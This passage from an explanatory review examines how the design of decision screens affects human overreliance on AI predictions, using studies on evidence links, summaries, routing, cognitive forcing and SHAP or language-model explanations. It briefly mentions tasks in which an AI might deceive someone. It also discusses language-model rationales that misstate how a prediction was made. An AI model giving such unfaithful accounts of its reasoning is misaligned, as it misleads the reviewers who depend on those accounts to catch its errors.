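Links reduced overreliance by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by six when there was one. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on the few wrong answers whose explanations were self-contradictory. Even in the best condition, more than two-thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer. The researchers deliberately used hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

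Links help even though few people open them, which is a little puzzling. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the benefit may come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what the pages say. That would explain why people agreed more with right answers, but not why they agreed less with wrong ones, since credible sources should make a wrong answer more believable too. The people who opened a link could account for all of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. They did so in 28% of cases where the answer was wrong and had no explanation, so a ten-point drop would require them to change their minds in a little over a third of those cases. If they do account for it, the links helped mainly because the pages were good and some people read them, and an office would gain more by getting more reviewers to read them.

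### Documents in the same window

Warren and colleagues put the source documents in the task window, in boxes that participants could click to open. The 208 online participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two documents the verdict was based on. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

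The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 69 saw an explanation of the verdict, and another of 70 saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Both explanations cited passages in the documents. The remaining 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

Participants in this experiment read far more than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Among those without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw the uncertainty explanation and 57% of those who saw the verdict explanation. (The paper's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether these three percentages are shares of people or of documents, but their average of about 65% fits the 64% of people.) Participants also reported using the documents in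 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information on the screen.

Because explanations were assigned at random, the gap between 83% and the other two figures is good evidence that they replace some reading. Someone who has just read what the documents supposedly say has less reason to open them. The reduced reading did no measurable harm here. Participants used 35.5% of the wrong predictions without an explanation, 32.1% with the uncertainty explanation and 39.5% with the verdict explanation, differences that could easily be due to chance. Across all three groups, they used 35.7% of the wrong predictions and 73.4% of the right ones. If choosing "do more research" counts as doubting the model, the discrimination ability d' is about 1.0, so participants could tell good predictions from bad ones, though far from perfectly.

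The experiment can't show that the documents caused this, because participants in every group could open them and we don't know how many wrong predictions people would have used without them. Comparing the 35.7% with the 68% to 83% in Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't help either, because participants there had to commit to an answer. In this experiment, they could choose "Do more research" without penalty, whereas a benefits reviewer who sent back every doubtful file for more research would soon have a backlog. Participants who chose that option also hadn't necessarily noticed anything wrong.

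The difference in reading is large, and larger than the figures suggest, because Kim and colleagues counted anyone who opened even one of three links, whereas the 64% had opened everything. The obvious explanation is that the documents were a click away in the same window, but other differences may have contributed. Warren and colleagues asked participants after each claim which information they had used, with "evidence" as one of the options, which may have prompted them to open it. Fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than trivia. Neither study gave some participants links and others the same documents in the window, so an effect of placement alone is plausible but untested.

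In the trial runs, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false. In the first three sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the model's prediction. The wording of the question may affect how much people read as strongly as the layout does. An office that wants its reviewers to read the source material could ask "How far can this person walk?" before "Do you accept the refusal?"

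Those who trusted the model less also reported using the documents more (r = −0.29). The correlation is weak and doesn't establish cause, but it is a concern for an office because the reviewers most likely to accept a wrong prediction may also be the least likely to open the file.

### Matching claim by claim

When a source passage appears in a side panel, reviewers still have to work out which parts of a long answer it supports. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to do this for them. It splits both the model's answer and the source papers into single claims and pairs those that match. Matched claims appear on teal cards. Red cards list relevant claims from the papers that the answer omits, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

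Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions with a chatbot's help. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler screen for the other. The simpler screen already showed verbatim passages in the window when the user clicked a sentence, so the comparison measures what the finer matching adds.

With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they edited the AI's text about as much as they did without it, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without on a scale where 1 means no edits. They also found PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05). More than half mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around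 90 seconds to answer a new question.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can show one without the others. PaperTrail increased scepticism, but whether it increased verification is unclear, because participants clicked more on average but varied enormously. Reliance didn't measurably change, though this is ambiguous, since someone who checked a paragraph and found it correct would also leave it alone. The study had 26 participants and didn't count the errors they removed, so it can't rule out that PaperTrail helps people catch mistakes. It does show that an office shouldn't take a drop in reviewers' trust as proof that they are checking more.

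Some facts have no passage to quote because the software calculated them. For example, a claimant's average income over twelve months may not appear in any document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this by citing the calculation. When the user points at a figure, a panel lists the steps behind it, such as which records the program selected and which two percentages it subtracted.

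Two experiments with 90 people each compared these citations with program code and with no explanation. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. In the first experiment, where all the statements were correct, the average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.55 with citations and 2.44 with code. Yet 17 of the 30 people who saw code described themselves as beginners or had no coding experience. Many of them can't have followed the code closely, so some of the extra confidence probably came from seeing that there were workings.

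In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. People rated the accuracy of these at 1.63 without an explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with citations. Unlike the other two screens, the citation screen also marked the wrong statements, and the discrepancies behind them, in red. The result shows that people believe a red mark, but an office whose software could reliably mark its own errors would have little need for a reviewer to find them. It is still unclear how well people spot a wrong figure from the steps alone. Law and colleagues also measured only how accurate the statements seemed, not what anyone decided.

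### Accurate quotations that mislead

All these displays help a reviewer confirm that a passage exists and matches what is on the screen, but a passage that passes this check can still mislead. Suppose the GP in the invented case had written, "She can walk 200 metres on a good day, with two rests." A program that quoted only "can walk 200 metres" would be quoting accurately, and an automatic search would find those words. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence out of context could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to the problem, but the researchers suspect that people would do worse with longer or more complex documents.

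Opening the whole page at the marked sentence best protects the reviewer from missing a qualification. PaperTrail stores the sentence before and the sentence after each passage, which helps when the qualification is close by, but a doctor may put it in the last paragraph. PaperTrail also finds candidate passages by similarity of wording and topic, so they may not support the claim. For example, "she can walk 200 metres" and "she cannot walk 200 metres" are worded almost identically but have opposite meanings.

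Selective retrieval is harder to catch because everything on the screen is correct. If the program in the invented case retrieves only the GP's letter and leaves out a specialist's report, the reviewer still gets an accurate quotation and a working link to the right page. Lonkar proposes measuring how many of the required values have a valid link to their source and how many of the links point to the right region. This screen would score 100% on both. A list of every document in the file, with a mark beside each one the program used, would at least show the reviewer that the specialist's report exists.

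### When a summary replaces the file

The UK Home Office has piloted a tool that takes reviewers further from the source. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two pilots from 2024. In one, a language model summarised asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Officials who had the summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%.

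The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it, and some said in interviews that this was why they saved little time. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The second tool, which searches the ministry's notes on conditions in other countries, supplied references, and users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries.

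Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. Because the specialists had screened the summaries, the pilot couldn't show whether officials would catch the bad ones that would otherwise reach them. To check for overreliance, the Home Office interviewed officials, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. The recruiters in the ICO's study show how unreliable such self-assessments can be.

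It isn't clear how far the tool has spread since. Norris (2026), the minister responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, that it was not yet in operational use. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, says the roll-out came that month. It also complains that applicants can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews, which excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

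The ministry's main safeguard is the requirement, which Norris stated in a second answer on 28 April, that officials read all the evidence and case notes. If they do, the summary only helps them find things in the material. But the tool's measured benefit is less time spent on transcripts, and the evaluation doesn't establish whether officials read everything more efficiently or read less.

A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group raises a more basic objection to the summaries. According to the immigration law website EIN, it argues that both tools "create new text" for the official instead of indexing the existing material. Johari (2026) draws the same contrast between retrieving testimony and reconstructing it. Wording matters in an asylum case because an official may refuse someone for seeming to contradict themselves, and a paraphrase can introduce a contradiction or remove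 one.

References wouldn't prevent a summary from omitting a decisive detail, but they would let the reviewer check for it. In the invented disability claim, a summary might read, "The GP reports that the claimant can walk 200 metres; a specialist notes greater difficulty." Both statements are true, but the summary omits the specialist's figure of 40 metres, which decides the case. If "greater difficulty" linked to the right line of the specialist's report, the reviewer could find that figure with one click.

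## Deciding whether and when to show the prediction

Even with the specialist's report open at the right line, the reviewer of the hypothetical disability claim may read it differently if the word "Refuse" is at the top of the screen. The designer has to decide whether to show the reviewer the model's prediction at all and, if so, whether to show it before or after the evidence and the reviewer's own answer.

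| Order | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction first (a recommendation-driven display) | It is quick, and the reviewer benefits from a model that is usually right | The reviewer may stop reading, or read only to confirm it |
| Evidence first, prediction later | The reviewer knows the file before seeing the prediction, which then serves as a check | Reading the file takes time, and a late prediction can still sway people |
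| Reviewer's answer first, then the prediction | The office learns what the reviewer thought independently | It takes longer, people dislike it, and they may cling to their first answer |
| No prediction (an evidence-only display) | The reviewer has nothing to defer to | The reviewer loses the model's right answers along with its wrong ones |

An evidence-only display shows the passages the model found, but not its verdict, reasoning or confidence. With the other three orders, the designer can also show the model's confidence. A reviewer could use that figure to concentrate on doubtful cases, or as an excuse to skip the rest.

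*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the choice between accepting advice and working out the answer, which takes effort. A rational person may accept the advice even when their own answer would more often be right. For example, a reviewer might be right in 85 of 100 files after reading each for 40 minutes, while the prediction is right in 80 and takes one minute to accept. The five extra correct decisions would take 65 more hours. Few people with a backlog would put in those hours unprompted, and showing only the evidence at least removes the one-minute option.

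### The Google DeepMind experiment

The most thorough comparison of displays is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. The majority view of three specially trained raters counted as correct.

The assistant was a language model that split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the prediction, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. The prediction was right for 87.7% of the sentences, while individual unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the prediction was right only 60.5% of the time.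 The main comparison uses these sentences because people could improve on the model's predictions there.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, used different screens. One group had no assistance but could search the web themselves. Another saw the model's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotes the model had selected (the evidence-only display). Six groups saw combinations that included the model's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two outputs, one giving reasons the sentence was accurate and the other giving reasons it was inaccurate.

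| Display | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence only | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. A caption in the paper puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, and only the lower figure fits the split between right and wrong predictions.)

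Evidence alone helped raters when the model was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the model was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the model's confidence performed similarly, with 84% accuracy when the model was right and clear overreliance when it was wrong. A plausible explanation is that the model often found useful pages but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so raters did better with the pages alone.

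The overall gain in accuracy from showing evidence alone is not firmly established. Its p-value was .023, but the researchers compared nine displays with no assistance and report no correction for multiple comparisons. The usual simple correction would require a p-value below about .006. Evidence alone was also significantly better than only two of the other assisted displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. The harm from showing reasoning plus a verdict when the model was wrong is much better established (p < .001). An office could therefore be fairly confident that reasoning plus a verdict misleads people on uncertain cases, but less confident that evidence alone makes them more accurate.

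It is less clear whether showing the verdict itself makes raters less accurate. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted raters, but the difference wasn't significant. For raters who also saw a confidence figure, the difference was barely significant (p = .042). These results are too similar to show that the confidence figure made raters less accurate. They do suggest that it is a poor safeguard against wrong verdicts, since the screen described confidence in words as well as numbers, such as "low (65%)", and people still relied on verdicts marked as doubtful.

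The debate group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten, though not significantly below the unassisted group. Its members did not over-rely on the model, but they also got no benefit when it was right. They may have ignored the assistant because the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better debate might raise the score.

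Raters took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than with none, and they took longest with search results alone.

### Practice and pay

The same pool of raters later returned for another round with more practice. Unassisted, they now got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, had done no measurable overall harm when the raters were beginners, but it now reduced their accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

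This round is probably the better guide for a benefit office, whose reviewers do the same work every day. They would benefit less from an assistant's conclusions, and deferring to those conclusions could override more of their own good judgement. But the raters were practised laypeople, and a benefits official with years of training might react differently.

Jain and colleagues also tried doubling raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. With this bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the model got wrong (67.1% against 61.4% without it), which suggests that some of their earlier mistakes came from lack of effort. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied too heavily on the model. The advantage of evidence over no assistance also shrank to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. *When Thinking Pays Off* instead proposes a bonus for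 deciding independently, which would more directly target the temptation to accept the model's verdict.

### A recommendation changes how much evidence people need

The puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller shows why screen design can matter even when accuracy stays the same. They compared five designs. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth used a hypothesis-driven display, which lets people explore the evidence for possible answers without recommending one. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time.

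Discrimination ability (d'), like accuracy, did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the group without AI, the decision threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with exploration tools added and 0.34 with an explanation added. It was about the same in the hypothesis-driven group. That group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

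Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it does harm depends on the threshold people start with. The baseline threshold was 1.16, which is very cautious. Suppose people have a d' of 1 and face 100 puzzles that contain the theme and 100 that don't. With a threshold of 1.16, they would find the theme in about 25 puzzles and report it in 5 that don't contain it. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37 and 9. Most people would consider finding 12 more themes worth four or five more false reports.

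If "yes" means "refuse this claim", the same shift produces 12 more justified refusals and four or five more wrongful ones. An office would be better off if it considers wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equally bad, but worse off if it considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad. The experiment can't settle which weighting is right, but it shows that a recommendation can change the balance between these errors without anyone deciding that it should.

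The threshold also fell between the training and test phases for people who saw a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation, so a brief trial might underestimate the effect. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the puzzles apart, but their thresholds were no different. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, half of them for training, so the estimates for each person are rough.

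### Leaving the confident cases to the model

An office could also use the model's confidence to decide which cases a person sees. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's answer whenever its confidence was above 62% and used people's answers for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence.

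That last figure relies on majority votes among several raters, who were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, whereas individual raters with the same display were right on 75.1%. Voting therefore added more than nine points, which an office with one reviewer per file would not gain. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, and the raters who saw evidence had more practice than the unassisted raters they were compared with. In the later round, where both groups worked at the same stage, routing was 90.3% accurate without assistance and 90.5% accurate with evidence. Routing beat the model in both rounds, but the benefit of the evidence display almost disappeared in the later one.

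Routing also misses many errors. The model made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them, more than half, were in sentences where its confidence was high, so no one reviewed them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The best version of routing was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the problems. On the deception problems, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both teams used, so lay raters probably have even fewer errors left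 to correct.

In the same study, people who saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about improved their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Offering an alternative did little to help people notice a mistake, and they tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

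Routing would fail for the invented disability claim. The model is 78% confident in the refusal, above the 62% cut-off, so the refusal would go out without a reviewer. That figure can't reflect a report the model didn't use or a rule it didn't have. A UK office would also face legal restrictions, because a refusal that nobody reviewed is a solely automated decision, and the file contains health data.

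### The case for showing the prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) provide the strongest support for disclosure in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They wanted to calculate the best policy without testing every possible screen. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the model's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search.

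The method relies on a single curve. Call the model's probability x, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. If the model decided alone, it would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy then follows:

1. **Compare people with the model at each x.** If V(x) is lower than the model's own accuracy, the model should decide. When x was 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time, but the model would have been right 81% of the time. At x = 0.5, the model was guessing and people were right 62% of the time.
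2. **Decide whether to disclose x in the remaining cases.** Suppose two statements have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the screen hides the difference, people know only that the average is 0.5. Disclosure is better if the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is higher than V(0.5), which is true when the curve bends upwards.

The estimated curve did bend upwards. The calculated policy was to let the model decide when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to show people the probability in between. The economists then tested this policy and several others on new participants:

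| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without a prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without a prediction | 74.7% |
| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

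The three rounded probabilities were 24%, 57% and 81%, roughly "probably false", "uncertain" and "probably true". They worked as well as exact figures, so a designer has little reason to show "78%" instead of "fairly confident". But reviewers can also use a coarse scale to decide which cases to read, as the manager in the ICO's recruitment case did with red, amber and green. The participants in this study had to judge every statement they saw.

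People put in less effort when the model's estimate was certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement than when the estimate was 50%. They still gave the estimate too little weight, mainly because they overrated what they had found out themselves. 29% of the statements they declared definitely false were true.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

On uncertain cases, Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing the prediction, while Jain and colleagues' results favour hiding it. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because showing the prediction in these cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). When a model is close to guessing, its prediction alone contains little information, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether people see it. Showing the verdict alone also made no significant difference in the DeepMind experiment.

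The material shown with the verdict had the larger effects. Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability and no argument. Their method assumes that people respond only to the probability, however the screen presents it, and the DeepMind experiment gives good reason to doubt that assumption for richer displays. People have an obvious reason to look up a claim marked "55% likely to be true", but several paragraphs of reasoning that end in "Accurate" make looking it up seem unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues had no evidence-only group, so we can't tell from their results whether quotes without a verdict would have worked better than the probability.

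The participants also had unusually good conditions for learning how far to trust the model. They read instructions explaining what the probabilities meant, took a quiz to check their understanding, and saw the right answer after every statement. A benefits reviewer may wait months for an appeal decision to provide that feedback, or may never get it.

The economists maximised average accuracy, which can be high even when people catch few of the model's errors. When people decided every case, showing them the probability each time raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. That benefits an office that must have a person review every file, but people could achieve the same gain just by following a model that was usually right.

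A compromise would be to show the prediction when the model is confident and only the evidence when it isn't. In the DeepMind experiment, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone when the model was more confident. But reviewers would soon work out that a missing prediction meant the model was unsure, and they might check less carefully when a prediction appeared, as it would for the invented claim.

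### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Designers have long hoped to prevent deference by making people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of this approach, which they called "cognitive forcing". Their methods included delaying the advice, providing a button to request it, and requiring people to answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Trust is the Same* that answering first reduced overreliance in that test more than showing an explanation did. They also describe a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had committed to an answer beforehand.

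Their own experiment found the opposite. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and predict which students would drop out. Half saw the model's prediction immediately (a one-step workflow), and half answered first, then saw the prediction and gave a final answer (a two-step workflow). The model was wrong about four of the 15 students. People in the two-step group accepted its wrong predictions significantly more often (p = .001). The estimated effect is equivalent to a rise in acceptance from 50% to about 61%.

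Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the model's suggestion. Another possible explanation is that seeing a matching prediction could make people who were already wrong less likely to reconsider. The study counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, even when the person had already given the same wrong answer. For example, the reviewer of the invented claim might read the GP's letter, enter "refuse", see that the model also predicts "refuse", and close the file before reaching the specialist's report. The reported results don't separate these explanations. The experiment included only four wrong predictions and had no real consequences for anyone, so it is a weak basis for abandoning the two-step workflow, but it does show that an office can't assume the workflow will reduce overreliance.

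The workflow has other drawbacks. People in the two-step group took an average of 16.4 minutes to complete the study, compared with 13.8 in the one-step group. Zhang (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, that several studies have found people dislike cognitive forcing. People who have already answered also tend to keep their answer. Spillner and colleagues' participants changed their minds only 35% of the time when the model's prediction differed from their answer.

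Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose not showing the prediction to anyone. One person and the model answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the prediction breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how this would have worked in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests. It would have been about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the model's advice.

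The improvement came from cases where the model was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tie-breaker independently reached the model's correct answer 71% of the time. When the model was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People who had the right answer kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time, but a tie-breaker rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, presumably because people and models often make mistakes on the same cases.

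The procedure suits an office that wants the most correct decisions overall and can assign a second person to the 22% to 49% of cases where the first disagrees with the model. It is a poor choice if the main aim is to catch the model's errors. In the invented claim, a first reviewer who found the 40 metres but applied the old 20-metre limit would agree with the model, so no second reviewer would see the file.

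### Letting the recommendation arrive late

The remaining option is to help the reviewer with the evidence from the start and show the recommendation near the end. Zhang tested a similar approach with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in a flight simulator. One group saw the airports ranked with a recommendation once an emergency began. A second saw hints about each airport throughout the flight, such as a warning of bad weather, but no recommendation. A third saw the hints during normal flight and a recommendation in the emergency, and a fourth saw only the data.

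In one scenario, Hanover looked best by the system's criteria but was a poor choice because of heavy traffic, which the system didn't consider. Pilots who had only the recommendation were the most likely to choose Hanover. Those who had been getting hints avoided it more often, even if they also saw the recommendation. Pilots with only the data avoided it most often, so the hints hadn't fully removed the AI's harmful effect.

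Pilots didn't decide faster with the recommendation alone than with the hints, because they had to work backwards to check the recommendation. It did save time in another scenario, where it confirmed a plan they had already formed from the hints. These comparisons are tentative because there were only 32 pilots spread over four designs, but the participants were professionals doing a realistic version of their own job, which is rare in this research.

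Like the specialist's report in the invented claim, heavy traffic at Hanover decides the case, and the system left it out. A benefits screen could follow the pilots' example by opening the documents first, asking the reviewer to enter the walking distance and the current limit, and only then showing "Refuse". A reviewer who had just entered a distance of 40 and a limit of 50 would have a specific reason to object, but if they had entered a distance of 200 from the GP's letter, the recommendation would seem right.

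## Giving reasons that can be checked

A reviewer who has taken 200 metres from the GP's letter in the invented claim might still catch the mistake if the screen gave reasons for the refusal. But "reason" is an ambiguous word. It can mean why the model made the prediction or why the decision is justified, and designers use it for at least three different displays:

| Display | Question it answers | In the invented claim |
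|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs moved the model's output, and by how much? | Walking distance of 200 m: +0.30 |
| Written justification | What can someone say in favour of this prediction? | "The claimant retains adequate mobility" |
| Rule applied to facts | Does the decision follow from the rule? | 200 m is more than 20 m, so refuse |

### Dividing a score among the inputs

A feature attribution divides the model's output for one case among its inputs, or features. SHAP, a widely used method, does this by addition:

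f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for case x, φ₀ is a base value (roughly, the average output without any facts about the case), and each other term is the contribution of one of the M inputs.

Suppose the invented model uses only two facts, the GP's walking distance and the absence of any walking aid from the file. Its score for refusal depends on which of them it has:

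| Facts the model has | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Walking distance only | 0.72 |
| No walking aid only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.78 |

If the distance comes first, it adds 0.32 and the walking aid then adds 0.06. In the opposite order, the walking aid adds 0.10 and the distance adds 0.28. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the distance gets 0.30 and the walking aid 0.08, and 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.78. (A model with 18 inputs has more than six quadrillion orders, so the software uses shortcuts or estimates.)

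The attribution shows the reviewer that the distance contributed most to the score, so they can check the GP's letter. But it doesn't show either of the model's two mistakes. The specialist's report was never an input, and neither was the 20-metre limit, which is the same for every claim, so they have no share of the score. Even if the attribution were perfectly accurate, the reviewer would still confirm the refusal.

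### Fluent is not the same as faithful

A language model can turn the same prediction into a paragraph of prose, which most people would rather read than a list of decimals. But the paragraph can be convincing whether or not it describes how the prediction was made. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's recommendation and rationale come from the same process of producing likely text. They regard the rationale as a plausible narrative, not an insight into the model's workings.

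For the invented claim, a language model might write, "The GP reports a walking distance of 200 metres, which is well above the current limit of 50 metres." Both figures are real and the refusal follows from them, but the model that made the prediction used a limit of 20 metres. The language model's explanation is a decent argument for the refusal, but it misstates how the prediction was made and hides the outdated limit, which a faithful explanation would have revealed.

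*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how loosely connected an explanation can be to the prediction it accompanies. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. One prompt asked for "pass" or "fail" first and an explanation afterwards. A language model generates text in order, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer, although both may reflect the same underlying computation. The researchers also asked for neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive versions. The prediction was the same in all three versions for 55 of 58 student cases and 56 of 58 income cases, while the strength of the argument varied as requested.

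Developers can test whether a justification is faithful by changing a fact and running the model again. If the justification for the invented refusal presented the missing walking aid as decisive, they could remove that fact and see the score fall only from 0.78 to 0.72. A reviewer with a queue of files usually can't do this.

An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model produced its score, and still give a bad reason for a decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a faithful explanation of some scores would have included "not a Dutch citizen", which was a terrible reason to suspect anyone. A faithful explanation lets a reviewer see what the model did, but the reviewer also needs the rule that governs the decision to check whether the decision is right.

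### CredWise: separate panels for separate kinds of reason

Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, builds this separation into a prototype for reviewing loan applications. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, using 18 features of 1.3 million past loans. The output for the reviewer then has four parts:

- **Model evidence:** the probability and the SHAP contributions that raised or lowered the risk.
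- **Policy evidence:** sections that a search tool retrieves from the lending policy, with their source.
- **Analytical evidence:** figures from a database, such as the average predicted risk across a portfolio.
- **Summary:** a structured overview of the other three.

The retrieved policy can't change the probability. Tiwari intends the separation to stop people from mistaking a generated explanation for a model output or a policy statement. In the invented claim, the policy panel could show the current 50-metre limit even though the model used a 20-metre limit, but it wouldn't lead anyone to the specialist's report.

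Tiwari assembled the full package for one applicant. The model's raw probability of default for that applicant was 90%, which a later calibration step reduced to 61%. If the SHAP contributions add up to the model's raw output, as the formula implies, they won't add up to the 61% that the reviewer is meant to use. The screen should show which figure the contributions explain.

Consistent attributions do not mean that the predictions are good. The model's ranking of features by importance was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. Yet it flagged 22,091 of the 2018 borrowers as likely defaulters, and 16,342 of them (74%) repaid their loans.

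In a small test, the search tool placed the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. No reviewers tried CredWise, so it is unknown whether people would keep the four parts separate in their minds. A reviewer in a hurry may read only the summary, which combines all four.

### What explanations did to people's decisions

In earlier experiments reviewed by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some explanations improved performance, some had no effect and some increased overreliance. The results of newer experiments on attributions and written justifications are a little more consistent, but not very encouraging.

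In the Leiden University master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested attributions on 70 people. Each judged 25 short news items as true or fake, saw one of five displays, and judged again. The displays were no AI, a prediction with a score, the prediction with SHAP highlights on the words that influenced it, similar highlights revealed three at a time, and these gradual highlights with a warning about the model's weaknesses. Yao chose items so that the model was wrong on 10 of the 25.

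When the model was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the prediction or also the full set of highlights. Some of them had agreed before they saw the prediction, so the model did not cause all of this agreement. People switched to the wrong answer less often when the highlights were revealed gradually, and ended up agreeing with wrong advice less often when they saw the warning, but the statistical evidence for both differences was weak. The warning may also have discouraged people from following correct advice.

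The lack of a benefit isn't surprising. Highlighting shows which words influenced the classifier's prediction, but a reviewer who wants to know whether an event took place has to look for evidence of it.

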